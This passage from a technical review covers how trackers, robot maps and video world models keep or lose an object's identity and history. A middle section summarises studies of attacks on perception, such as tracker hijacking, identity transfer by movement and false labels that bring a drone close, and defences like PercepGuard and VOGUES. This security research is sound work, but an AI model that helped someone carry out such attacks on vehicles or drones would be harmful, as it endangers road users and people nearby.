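*How many Observations are Enough?* (2022) reports that some models suddenly lose a lot of accuracy when a single time step is removed from the history. A tracker that resets an object's history could therefore harm the forecast disproportionately if the forecasting model wasn't trained on new tracks.

These figures probably understate how much a reset harms the forecast. The shortest history on Argoverse 2 was one second, and a tracker that keeps restarting may never accumulate that much. The models also received cleaned-up recordings, while a newly started track has a poor velocity estimate. Scoring only the best of six forecasts hides some of the harm too, because a model can cover several possibilities without identifying which is most likely.

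Another remedy is to reconstruct the missing past. *TaPD* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the earlier path from the observed part and the surroundings. Given one second of motion, it reconstructed the previous four seconds with an average error of 0.38 metres, counting the best of six estimates. Yet adding this step reduced the final forecast error only from 0.621 to 0.617 metres, because other changes to the training had already recovered most of the lost accuracy. The complete system took 89 milliseconds for a one-second history, compared with 23 for DeMo.

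A reconstruction can't add observations. If the agent has the object's real history in an old track, it would do better to reconnect the two tracks than to guess what the old one contains.

### What a mixed-up history costs

A history that includes another object's positions can be much worse for forecasting than a short one. Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *MTP*, compared forecasts from correct past paths with forecasts from a real tracker's output, using two sets of driving recordings, nuScenes and KITTI. They looked separately at objects affected by identity switches and objects affected by fragments, in which the tracker loses an object or places it too far from its true position.

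| Dataset and tracking error | Cases | Forecast error with correct history | Forecast error with tracker's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, identity switch | 33 | 0.100 m | 2.820 m |
| KITTI, fragment | 330 | 0.177 m | 1.621 m |
| nuScenes, identity switch | 4,160 | 0.473 m | 8.345 m |
| nuScenes, fragment | 3,365 | 0.621 m | 14.520 m |

The errors are larger on nuScenes partly because its forecasts cover six seconds, versus one second on KITTI. Weng and colleagues attribute the harm from identity switches to the false velocities they create. For instance, if a track jumps to a car 3.5 metres away in the next lane between frames half a second apart, the object seems to move sideways at 7 m/s. A forecast that continues this movement for six seconds will be 42 metres off.

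In both datasets, these tracking errors occurred about once per object on average. In 50 minutes of nuScenes recordings, about 200 errors affected objects within five metres of the car.

The figures don't isolate the effect of category changes, and a label change won't always cause an eight-metre error. If the tracker only starts a new track, the new history is short but belongs entirely to the right object. A label change is most dangerous when it makes the tracker match an object's detection to a neighbour's track.

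### Carrying the tracker's uncertainty into the forecast

A tracker normally commits to one set of matches in each frame. Weng and colleagues kept the best sets, up to 20. They forecast from each set, then used clustering to select a small, varied group of forecasts. This resembles averaging over categories, except that the uncertainty is about which observations belong together.

Keeping 20 sets of matches reduced the average error for nuScenes objects with identity switches from 8.345 to 3.923 metres, with the same number of final forecasts. Across all nuScenes objects, the error at the end of the forecast fell from 3.819 to 2.512 metres. The scores again count only the best forecast, so they show that a good one was usually available but not that a planner could have identified it. Keeping 20 sets also slowed tracking on KITTI from 207 frames a second to 8, too slow for recordings made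 at 10 frames a second. With ten sets, tracking ran at 25 frames a second.

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Track Is It Anyway?*, went further and removed the matching step. Their model forecasts directly from the detections and from scores for how likely each pair is to be the same object. This reduced forecast errors by up to 57.9% overall and up to 88.6% in cases with tracking errors.

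Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, kept a single track but attached an uncertainty to each past position. If candidate detection k has weight wₖ, position μₖ and covariance Σₖ, the total uncertainty is

Σ wₖ Σₖ + Σ wₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the weighted average position and both sums run over the candidates. The left-hand sum is the uncertainty about where each detection is, and the right-hand sum is the uncertainty about which detection is the right one. Suppose two equally likely candidates are two metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. In the direction between them, the total variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 metres.

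All three forecasting models tested improved when given this uncertainty, and also when trained on histories with realistic tracking errors. But the method stores the midpoint between the two candidates, where there may be nobody. It also doesn't try to repair a completed identity switch, after which the tracker may assign high confidence to the wrong person.

### Driving models without a list of tracks

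An end-to-end driving model learns to plan a path from sensor data, and may not keep an explicit list of tracks. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes end-to-end forecasting, in which a model predicts paths directly from raw data such as camera images and lidar. Without a track list, no rule can delete an object's track when its label changes, so the Tempe fault can't occur in that exact form.

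A model that never assigns labels can still lose an object's history. If its input covers only the last second, it loses everything older for every object. If it has a longer memory, what it retains depends on its training, and a pedestrian's earlier movement could still lose its influence on the forecast when she begins to look more like a cyclist.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting without tracks can work well. Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared three models on the Lyft recordings. One received the positions of objects over the past second, but not which positions belonged to the same object. Its average error over a five-second forecast was 1.379 metres. The two models that used tracks did better with perfect tracking, at 1.328 and 1.345 metres, but worse with a real tracker, at 1.478 and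 1.485 metres. In a simulation, the model without tracks did better once the chance of an identity switch exceeded about 1% per track.

That model still relied on a separate system to detect the objects, so it is only a partial guide to the end-to-end models of 2025 and 2026. Earlier attempts to train the whole sequence together had mixed results. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) predicted future positions directly from lidar and then worked backwards to where each object had started. Their method did better than the systems they compared it with. But *PPT* (2024) reports that forecasting models trained end to end were less accurate than systems built from separate parts.

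Replacing explicit records with learned ones doesn't remove identity errors either. The tracker in *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* carries each person forward as a list of learned numbers, and it still mistakes one person for another. The numbers change abruptly before such a mistake, so a developer could use those changes as a warning sign, but only in a model that keeps a separate description of each object.

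End-to-end models therefore avoid one way of losing history, but there is little evidence that they avoid the underlying problem, and they make it harder to detect. Ivanovic and colleagues note that such models use category probabilities only implicitly, which makes it difficult to examine the effect of an uncertain category. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read the labels and predicted paths in a log. An end-to-end model might leave only the sensor data and the planned route. Investigators could still test the model by changing an object's appearance in a recording while keeping its movement the same. If the planned route changed abruptly, the model would probably be giving too much weight to appearance.

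### What alternating forecasts do to a plan

A planner updates the car's route or speed many times a second, so if the forecast alternates, the plan can too. If an object's predicted path switches every 0.3 seconds between staying in its lane and crossing in front of the car, the planner brakes for each predicted crossing and releases the brakes when the prediction switches back.

Limits on how quickly braking can build up make this worse. Under Uber's limit of 5 metres per second squared each second, 1.2 seconds of continuous braking would reduce the car's speed by 3.6 m/s. Two 0.3-second bursts in the same period, each released immediately, would reduce it by only 0.45 m/s, which is an eighth of the reduction for half the braking time.

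A developer can prevent this by making the planner wait until a forecast has lasted for, say, half a second. But a forecast that changes every 0.3 seconds never lasts that long, so the car might not brake at all.

Another solution is to make the forecasts more consistent. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) gives an example in which two people meet and separate, and an identity switch then makes the forecast for one of them very different from those just before. The paper's method favors matches that keep successive forecasts similar. Weng and colleagues found that it reduced forecast error by 13% on one dataset, and by 25% when combined with their own method. However, favoring consistency can also preserve a mistake, because successive forecasts can be similar and still be wrong.

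Averaging the forecast over categories keeps it steady when the category probabilities change only slightly. If "unknown" and "vehicle" alternate between 41% and 39% while "pedestrian" stays at 20%, the most likely category keeps changing, but the chance that a pedestrian will cross stays the same, so the planner can slow down steadily. This doesn't work if the classifier jumps from near certainty in one category to near certainty in another, as the Lyft software often did, because the average jumps too. The agent would first have to combine the evidence over time.

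Averaging can also make a car too cautious. If the car gives every unidentified object a small chance of being a pedestrian about to cross, it may slow down for plastic bags and shadows. Past motion helps here too, because an object that hasn't moved for several seconds is less likely to enter the road than one that has been moving toward it.

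## Attacks that change an object's category or identity

The tracking and forecasting errors described so far are accidental, but someone could also cause them deliberately. Fooling a detector for a single frame achieves little, because trackers tolerate brief misses. Corrupting an object's track can do more harm, because the software keeps using the track after the interference stops. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) reviews how researchers have moved from testing whether a camera misses a person in one frame to testing whether the system keeps linking the right path to the right identity.

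According to *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), an attacker can target the detector, data association, or the component that opens and closes tracks. Two of the attacks it describes disrupt association by changing an object's label, either to background or to a wrong category.

### Hijacking a track through the detector

An early study by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, tested attacks on a detector and tracker together. Their tracker kept an unmatched track for 60 frames, or two seconds of video, and needed six frames of detections to open a new one. An attacker would have to hide an object from the detector for 60 frames in a row to erase it from the tracker. Jia and colleagues calculated that this required a success rate of at least 98% per frame, which no existing attack had achieved.

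An alternative attack, called tracker hijacking, makes the detector report an object slightly away from its true position. The tracker then infers a false velocity from this detection. By the time the detector recovers, the track may be too far from the real object to match it. The false track can then last up to two seconds, while the real object has no track for 0.2 seconds.

The researchers tested this attack on 20 clips hand-picked from 100 random driving recordings. In half, they tried to make a parked car seem to move into the road, which could cause an emergency stop. In the other half, they tried to make the car ahead seem to leave the lane, which could cause a collision. Hijacking required successful attacks on two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. However, they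 altered the video digitally and did not test how a vehicle would respond to the false tracks.

Keeping unmatched tracks for five frames instead of 60 would not have prevented the hijacking, which took about as few frames with the shorter memory. The false track would have disappeared sooner, after about 0.17 seconds, but an attacker could also have erased a real object by hiding it for only five frames.

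Trackers with learned memory have a similar weakness. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked five trackers that carry a learned description of each object from frame to frame. The attacks caused in some cases ten or more times as many identity switches and lowered HOTA by as much as 30 points. Built-in long-term memory made the effects last longer.

### Transferring an identity by movement alone

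An attacker can also corrupt a track without fooling the detector. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who moves so that the tracker gives the attacker's identifier to someone else nearby. The detections remain accurate and the category labels don't change. The tracker chooses the set of matches with the best total score, and if the attacker's movement differs enough from the tracker's prediction, the wrong matches can score better than the right ones.

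A surveillance system might then follow the wrong person, and a car might forecast one pedestrian's path from another's history.

The attacker has to know the camera's position and angle and be able to watch the target. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the tracking algorithm and calculates each step. Wang and colleagues simulated this 100 times in each of three settings. The attack always succeeded against SORT, a simple tracker that relies on motion. The same movements, unchanged, succeeded 45% to 93% of the time against five other trackers. When simulated pedestrians crossed paths with no attack, the trackers confused them in 0% to 16% of cases.

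The attack was much less reliable when real people carried it out without calculating their steps. Its success rate against SORT fell to between 25% and 37.5%, depending on the setting and on whether the two people wore similar clothes. Across all six trackers it ranged from 0% to 45%, compared with 0% to 20% for ordinary crossings. The real-world test also had a looser definition of success, requiring only that one identifier pass to the other person.

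Comparing people's appearance as well as their movement often helped trackers resist attacks. StrongSORT, which does both and has a more adaptable motion filter, resisted every real-world attack except in one setting where people wore similar clothes, where 15% succeeded. But DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, did worst. Attacks on it succeeded 50% to 75% of the time, and it often confused people even without an attack.

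Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth information from lidar or several cameras, so that the tracker can separate people who overlap in the image. Developers could also tune the motion model to allow for unusual movements, but this might cause more identity switches in normal traffic.

### Checking whether an object moves like its category

When an attacker changes only the label, the object's history can expose the change. In a case study in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a car identifies a stop sign for three frames and begins to slow down. From the fourth frame on, an attacker changes the label to a speed limit sign. Traditional driving software would then ignore the stop sign, but a language model given seven frames detected the inconsistency.

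*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general check called PercepGuard. A neural network predicts an object's category using only the position, height and width of its box in successive frames, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. For example, a "person" who stays directly ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph is probably a mislabelled vehicle.

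PercepGuard's check needs about five frames. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their test recordings had only five frames a second. The check therefore used nearly a second of movement in their tests, and 0.17 seconds of movement might not be enough.

The tested attacks made the detector label a car as a person. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, also tried to evade it by changing the shape of the bounding box.

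| Attacker | Test data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of PercepGuard | Driving recordings | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive, alters a small patch | Driving recordings | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, alters a large patch | Driving recordings | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, can alter over half the image | Driving recordings | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, large patch; PercepGuard also uses speed data | Simulation | 99.4% |
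| As above, but the attacker also falsifies the car's own speed | Simulation | 85.3% |
| As above, but the attacker also falsifies lidar data | Simulation | 72.7% |

Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising detection from 86% to 99%. This is plausible, because a pedestrian can't match a fast car's speed. But the 86% comes from real recordings and the 99% from a simulation, so the change of data may explain some of the improvement.

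In physical tests, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks that displayed false images on a vehicle ahead. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

PercepGuard also raised false alarms for about 5% of ordinary objects in the recordings and 8% in the simulation. If an attacker tampers with one object in 10,000, a system that detects 99% of attacks and has a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 500 false alarms for every correct one, so a car can't brake hard at every alarm.

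### Checking whether an object has the right parts

PercepGuard assumes that the track is correct and the label may be wrong. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) tested it against attacks that moved a vehicle's track sideways, as if the vehicle were changing lanes. PercepGuard detected none of them, because the false movement was normal for a vehicle.

Their own system, VOGUES, instead uses a separate neural network to find parts of objects, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. It then tries to pair every tracked object with one set of parts of the right category in roughly the same place. After a hijacking, no parts are found at the track's reported position, and the real object's parts have no matching track. Another network checks whether the parts move plausibly over time.

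When attackers didn't know about VOGUES, it detected at least 99.49% of attacks using digitally altered images and video. In physical tests, it detected every attack involving pedestrians and about 91% of those involving vehicles. Its false-alarm rate was 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance. Muller and colleagues give an overall rate of 3.29%, which can't be an average of these two because it is higher than both.

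How well VOGUES resists adaptive attackers is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, they must make changes to the image 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks, but according to the results section, the changes must be 49.9% stronger than in a non-adaptive attack. With no limit on the changes, an adaptive attacker could always succeed. In 40 simulated driving videos, the researchers allowed changes only to surfaces that an attacker could physically reach. VOGUES detected 10% of these attacks, 5% failed for other reasons, and 85% succeeded.

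VOGUES detected every successful adaptive attack in the physical tests, but ordinary lighting partly washed out the changes the attacks made. This is good evidence that such attacks are difficult with modest equipment, but weaker evidence that they would be difficult for an attacker with a large budget.

### Using measurements the attacker can't change

An object's history is a better check on its label if the two come from different sensors. PercepGuard gets both from the camera, so one attack can corrupt both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies the same idea to hostile uncrewed boats disguised as ordinary vessels, but compares the camera's label with movement measured by radar. A disguise doesn't change the radar measurements, so the attacker also has to make the boat move like the kind of vessel it resembles.

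The test combined recorded movements of real vessels with simulated attacks. For boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for the defended site at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how quickly they were approaching the site detected 94% to 95%, while a check on speed alone detected 12%. Raising an alarm when a vessel failed either check gave a false-alarm rate of 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational boats. Separate thresholds for each category worked better than shared ones, so the label was useful even though an attacker could fake it.

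A boat that stays below both thresholds escapes detection but needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. The tracks came from ships' own position reports instead of radar, so the test doesn't include radar errors or the difficulty of matching a radar track to the right boat in the image.

Attackers can also target lidar. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a system that checks whether detected objects are where their earlier movement suggests they should be. The system detected fake cars with a 98% success rate, but the paper leaves smaller objects to future work.

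### From recordings to moving vehicles

Most of these studies measured changes to a label or a track but didn't include a vehicle that acted on it. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. Their attack made the drone misjudge that distance and fly closer. When the researchers knew the tracking model, the attack brought the drone close enough to be captured or crashed in every physical test. It also affected three commercial drones whose software they didn't know.

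Xie and colleagues made the false track change gradually and keep a plausible shape. They report that this lets the attack bypass PercepGuard, VOGUES and PhySense. PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of evidence to detect wrong labels. The drones in their study track one chosen person with a camera, so the results don't carry over directly to a car that tracks many objects with several sensors. But the results show that an attack on a track can work outdoors and affect how a real vehicle moves.

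For cars, the simulated success rates probably overstate the danger from an attacker with ordinary skills and equipment. The defences' results in physical tests may be too favourable, because the defences faced weaker attacks there than in simulation.

### Whether to keep the history after a label change

If software discards an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did, an attacker could erase that history with one false label. Erasing an object from Jia and colleagues' tracker, by comparison, took 60 frames of interference. An attacker who kept changing the label could also prevent the software from ever estimating the object's velocity reliably. PercepGuard couldn't help if its own history restarted before it had enough frames to identify the object's movement.

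Keeping an object's history can preserve a false velocity or another person's path. But discarding the history after a label change would rarely remove these errors, because tracker hijacking and identity transfer don't need to change the label.

The measurements therefore support keeping an object's history when its label changes, although none of these studies compared keeping the history with discarding it under the same attacks. Software still shouldn't trust the history unconditionally, since PercepGuard missed every hijacked track. Evidence from outside the track, such as an object's visible parts or a radar measurement, can show that the history is wrong.

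Even then, the software doesn't have to delete the track's whole history. After a hijacking, the positions from before the first false detection are still correct. The software can ignore only the suspicious part and use the rest to reconnect the real object to its old track.

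## Robot object maps and learned world models

Driving software usually deletes a track after a second or two without a match. A household robot may have to recognize a mug it last saw yesterday, which someone may have moved since. The robot can't extrapolate the mug's motion, so it has to rely on what the mug looks like, where it is and what the classifier calls it. If a changed label makes the robot miss the match, it can lose days of observations, compared with seconds for driving software.

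### Linking names to sensor data

*Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defines the anchoring problem in robotics as creating and maintaining the link between symbols and percepts that refer to the same physical object. A symbol is a name that the robot's planner uses, such as "cup-4", and a percept is a piece of sensor data, such as part of a camera image. Of the paper's three operations, "find" creates the link, "track" maintains it while the object is in view, and "reacquire" restores it after the robot has lost sight of the object. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2001) adds partial matching, in which a percept matches only part of an object's description.

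A later system, which Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019) describe in *Semantic Relational Object Tracking*, shows how a changed label affects reacquisition. The system keeps a record, called an anchor, for every object it has seen. It compares each new detection with the stored anchors on category, colour, size, position and the time since the last observation, and scores each comparison from 0 to 1. The category score is

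exp(−|a − b| ÷ (a + b)) if the labels are the same, and 0 if they differ,

where a and b are the classifier's confidence in the two labels. Two "mug" labels with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.61. "Mug" and "cup" score zero, and so do "mug" and "banana".

Persson and colleagues collected 5,400 examples of people's matching decisions to train a function that combines the five scores and decides whether the detection matches. A category score of zero doesn't rule out a match, but after a long absence there may be little else to support one. The time score is 2 ÷ (1 + eᵏ), where k is the time since the last observation, so the score falls to about 0.01 when k reaches 5. The position score falls to 0.37 for an object one metre from its old place. If someone has moved the object and the classifier has relabelled it, only colour and size still clearly support a match. When the match fails,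 the system creates a new anchor, and the old one stays in memory with the object's history.

The classifier in this system chose among 101 household categories, and its first choice was right 73.4% of the time. If its errors were independent from one visit to the next, it would change an object's label on at least 39% of return visits. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same object.

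The system also builds each identifier from the label, so an object first classified as a cup might permanently be "cup-4". This is harmless if the rest of the software treats the identifier as an arbitrary string. But if another component reads the category from the identifier, it will still treat the object as a cup after the category is corrected.

A robot can also respond to a failed match by gathering more evidence. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues classified the ways anchoring can fail and used a planner that accounts for sensing and uncertainty to help a mobile robot recover.

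### Maps that store categories

Robots that build maps have a similar problem matching what they see to landmarks. In 2017, Sean Bowman and colleagues proposed a method that uses category labels to help decide which landmark a robot is looking at. If a door and a chair are close together on the map, the label "door" makes the door the more likely match. The method weights each possible landmark instead of choosing one, so a wrong label shifts the weights but doesn't necessarily add a duplicate landmark to the map.

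Other maps store category probabilities for each small patch of surface and update them whenever the camera sees the patch. A changed label then adjusts some probabilities without deleting anything. But these maps have no entries for whole objects, so they have nowhere to store the fact that a chair has moved or belongs to someone. Software can group neighbouring patches with the same label into objects, but then a sofa splits in two if the classifier labels one half "sofa" and the other half "bed".

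### Matching objects by their descriptions

A 3D scene graph is a map that represents objects and rooms as nodes and the relations between them as links. Ferraina, Brienza and colleagues (2026) tested one called *LOST-3DSG* on a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and their experiment comes close to a direct test of relabelling. A vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, recorded each object's label, colour and material in words, along with a short description. The software scored how well these matched its stored records and created a new record if no match was good enough. The description counted for 40% of the score, colour for 30%, and label and material for 15% each, so even a completely different label could lower the score by only 0.15.

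Across three scenes with 3, 21 and 9 objects, people moved objects 18 times and removed them 9 times. Ferraina and colleagues repeated the test with some of the clues left out. They report fractions, which correspond to these counts:

| Clues used for matching | Moves recorded correctly (of 18) | Removals recorded correctly (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 17 | 7 |
| All except the label | 16 | 5 |
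| All except the description | 12 | 6 |
| Description only | 15 | 4 |
| Label only | 10 | 3 |

Matching by label alone did worst. Ferraina and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous categories and labels the model made up. But adding the label to the other three clues helped slightly. This agrees with the tracking results, in which the category worked better as one clue among several than as a strict requirement.

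The experiment was small, and nobody changed the labels deliberately, so it doesn't separate the effects of relabelling from other causes of failure. Descriptions can also vary from one view to the next. Ferraina and colleagues warn that this can split one object's identity between several records. Their system doesn't average descriptions over time.

The scores also don't measure whether an object kept its history. When the robot finds a known hammer in an unexpected place, the software marks the old record as uncertain and creates a new one at the new position. The software deletes the old record after the robot looks at the original place and finds nothing there. The map then correctly shows one hammer, but the published procedure has no step that copies the old record's history into the new one.

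### Leaving the name until someone asks

Some recent scene graphs store an object's visual features instead of assigning it a category. In *TRACKGRAPH*, Hellesylt, Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues (2026) divide the scene into segments and describe each one with features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical form. When someone asks for a "mug", the software ranks the segments by how similar their features are to those of the word. The name can change between requests without affecting any record, because the software doesn't use names to match segments.

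The software still has to recognize objects on a return visit. It actively rebuilds only the surroundings within 8 metres of the robot, so when the robot comes back to a place, the software builds the surfaces again and could give the same sofa a second node. To prevent this, it compares new segments with nearby old ones. For a match, at least 42% of the new segment's points must lie within 10 centimetres of the old segment, the appearance similarity must be at least 0.70, and the average of the overlap and the similarity must be at least 0.65. A segment that barely passes the overlap test therefore needs an appearance similarity of at least 0.88.

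Under these rules, a chair moved across the room can't match its old node, however similar it looks, because the overlap is zero. The map therefore avoids duplicates caused by relabelling but not by movement. *DGSG-Mind* (2026), which describes another scene graph, warns that checking shape or appearance may not be enough when an object's appearance changes or something hides it, and combines both checks with evidence about meaning.

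Hellesylt and colleagues tested naming and retrieval, but did not separately measure how often their system recognized an object on a return visit. On Replica, a set of simulated rooms, the system's best-matching names included a correct name or synonym for 50% of an average object's points. The system stores features from separate tracks of an object separately, and averaging them lowered this figure to 45%. A mug can look different from above and from the side, so an average may describe neither view well. In three large buildings, a four-legged robot using the system found every object the researchers asked for.

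### Treating identity as something to infer

All these systems eventually decide whether a detection matches an old record, and an early mistake can be hard to undo. Another approach is to assign a probability to each possibility instead of choosing one. Hanna Pasula, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed this idea for academic citations in the early 2000s. Authors cite the same paper in many forms, so software has to infer both which citations refer to the same paper and how many papers there are.

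Uncertainty about an object's category is separate from uncertainty about its identity. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) calls the first "type uncertainty", as when a target could be a vehicle or a person, and the second "reference uncertainty", as when it is unclear which object a sensor is detecting. A robot may be sure that it is looking at a mug without knowing whether it is the mug it saw yesterday.

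Suppose a robot saw a blue mug on a desk yesterday and sees a blue object on a shelf today. Before considering the object's label, the robot assigns a 50% probability that it is the same mug. Its classifier then labels the object "bowl". If the classifier gives that label to this mug 10% of the time and to other objects that might be on the shelf 20% of the time, the probability that the object is the mug falls to 33%.

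The robot then checks the desk and finds it empty. Suppose the desk was certain to be empty if the mug is on the shelf, and had a 20% chance of being empty otherwise, because someone might have taken the mug away. Finding it empty multiplies the odds that the object on the shelf is the mug by five, to 5:2, or a probability of 71%. If someone had told the robot yesterday that the mug was cracked, it should now be at least 71% sure that the object on the shelf is cracked. A system that had decided it was a different object when it saw the label would have needed some way to reconnect the records.

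*Movement based social interactions with label uncertainty* (2026) applies this approach to animals filmed by drones. An animal may leave the frame and come back, so the model treats the animal's identity in each observation as unknown. When the gaps are long and positions are the only data, every sighting might start with a different identifier, and the model has to infer which sightings are of the same animal.

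The main drawback is the number of possibilities. Ten sightings can be divided among an unknown number of objects in 115,975 ways, so software usually examines a sample of plausible groupings. Persson and colleagues kept their probabilistic reasoning partly separate from their anchoring system because tracking many competing hypotheses requires too much computation as the possibilities multiply.

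### World models with unnamed slots

A learned world model may have no object identifiers or category list. In a slot-based model, a fixed number of slots compete to represent the parts of an image. Each slot is a list of numbers that training encourages to describe one object, but no label marks slot 3 as the dog. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) explains that a slot's index doesn't identify an object by itself, so a video model needs some way to keep an object in the same slot from frame to frame.

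Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, show how an object can lose its slot. In one video, a capsized kayak hides the kayaker. Earlier models update every slot in every frame, so the kayaker's slot begins to describe the visible hull. When the kayaker reappears, they assign him to another slot, and what the first slot had stored about him is lost.

Their remedy gives each slot an activation score α between 0 and 1 in each frame:

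new state = α × (state suggested by the current frame) + (1 − α) × (old state).

If α is zero while the kayaker is hidden, his slot stays unchanged. Even a small α gradually overwrites it. After 30 frames, 74% of the original state's weight remains when α is 0.01, but only 21% when α is 0.05. Training therefore penalizes intermediate scores. A slot with low activation also has little influence on the model's reconstruction of the image, so training doesn't push it to describe other things.

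Nguyen and colleagues tested this on OVIS, a set of crowded real videos in which objects often hide one another. Their model scored 36.9 out of 100 on IDF1, while the best earlier slot model scored 4.3. The new model's score fell from 38.9 for objects that were never hidden to 22.0 for those hidden for more than 20 frames, and the best earlier model's fell from 2.6 to 0.9. The earlier models did badly even with objects that stayed in view, so occlusion can't fully explain the gap. On short synthetic videos, the new model did no better than earlier ones on IDF1.

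These results measure whether a model loses track of an object's identity, mostly when the object is occluded. They don't measure reclassification, because the slots have no categories. The nearest equivalent is an object whose appearance gradually changes while it stays visible, which Nguyen and colleagues leave as an open problem. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) addresses it by storing an object's current appearance separately from its more stable identity information, so a change in appearance doesn't have to overwrite everything the model has stored about the object.

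### Video models without object records

Many video world models predict future images, or numerical summaries of them, without using slots for individual objects. Any information about an object is spread across the model's internal state, so researchers can't check directly for a record of it. Instead, they hide the object and examine what the model predicts.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model. Its encoder turns video into numerical features, and its predictor fills in the features of hidden regions. The researchers hid a moving ball and compared the prediction for the hidden region with two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one without it. In the middle-sized of three models, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes at first, and in none 0.27 seconds later. The score was higher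 with a stationary ball, averaging 41% from about half a second on, but copying the last visible features would have scored 97% to 98%.

The encoder still had the missing information, but the predictor barely used it. When a box closed over the ball, a simple statistical test of the encoder's features identified whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The same kind of test found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second.

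The result depends on the test conditions. When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding scene, as in the model's original training, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The study used computer-generated scenes and did not include the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predicts video piece by piece, had trouble mainly when a ball was in a moving box. After the ball had spent about one second in a stationary box, the model's predictions favoured finding it there in 97% of scenes, and after two seconds in 87%. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%.

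Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 to keep track of a ball in a box, but a persistent belief can also be wrong. They trained one predictor on videos of hands closing around a coin. It then predicted a coin in the reopened hand even when someone had visibly taken the coin away before the hand closed. After they added such cases to the training data and also trained the encoder, the model correctly predicted all eight held-out examples from one collection of videos.

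Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemBench*, tested nine models that generate video as a user moves a virtual camera. The camera turned away from a person or object and came back, up to three times. A separate test asked whether an event, once started, continued while the camera looked elsewhere. A perfect score in each column is 1, and these are five of the nine models:

| Model | Person's identity | Object's appearance | Events out of view |
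|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.294 |
| Evoke | 0.550 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| LingBot-World | 0.393 | 0.448 | 0.808 |
| SANA-WM | 0.134 | 0.328 | 0.415 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.019 | 0.471 | 0.240 |

Across the nine models, the scores for identity and object appearance fell by more than 0.2 on average between the first return and the third. The models generate each new segment from their own earlier output, so a small error in someone's face can become part of the reference for later segments. Part of the decline comes from the camera, which returned less accurately each time.

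HY-WorldPlay appears to preserve things well, but it scored only 0.294 on events that change them, mainly because it had trouble starting those events. A model gets zero for any event it fails to start, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of them. It averaged about 0.93 on the events it did start, so it continued those well.

Other tests did find that models freeze events while the camera is turned away. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models. In the paper's example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, so it should be on the bed when the camera returns. The models tended to resume such events where they had left off. Making one model, Wan, about ten times larger lowered its score for showing returning objects in the correct state from 0.66 to 0.62. In *MemoBench* (2026), which used 360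 clips, no model scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear correctly.

Access to old observations helps. Zhou and colleagues tested one model, LingBot-World-v2, with different parts of its history. It scored 0.392 for a person's identity with only recent frames. When older frames showing the relevant view were added, it scored 0.547, slightly above the 0.534 it scored with its complete history.

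Some losses may come from the software that runs a model. *Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) argues that servers often discard a model's internal state after each request, on the assumption that it can be recomputed. For some world models it can't, so discarding it loses information the model had kept. *WorldRuler* (2026) instead keeps explicit object states outside the video generator and links them to regions of the generated image.

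All of these video tests hide an object or turn the camera away. They measure whether a model preserves an object while it is out of view, but not what happens when a visible object starts to look like something else.

### Notes that language-model agents keep

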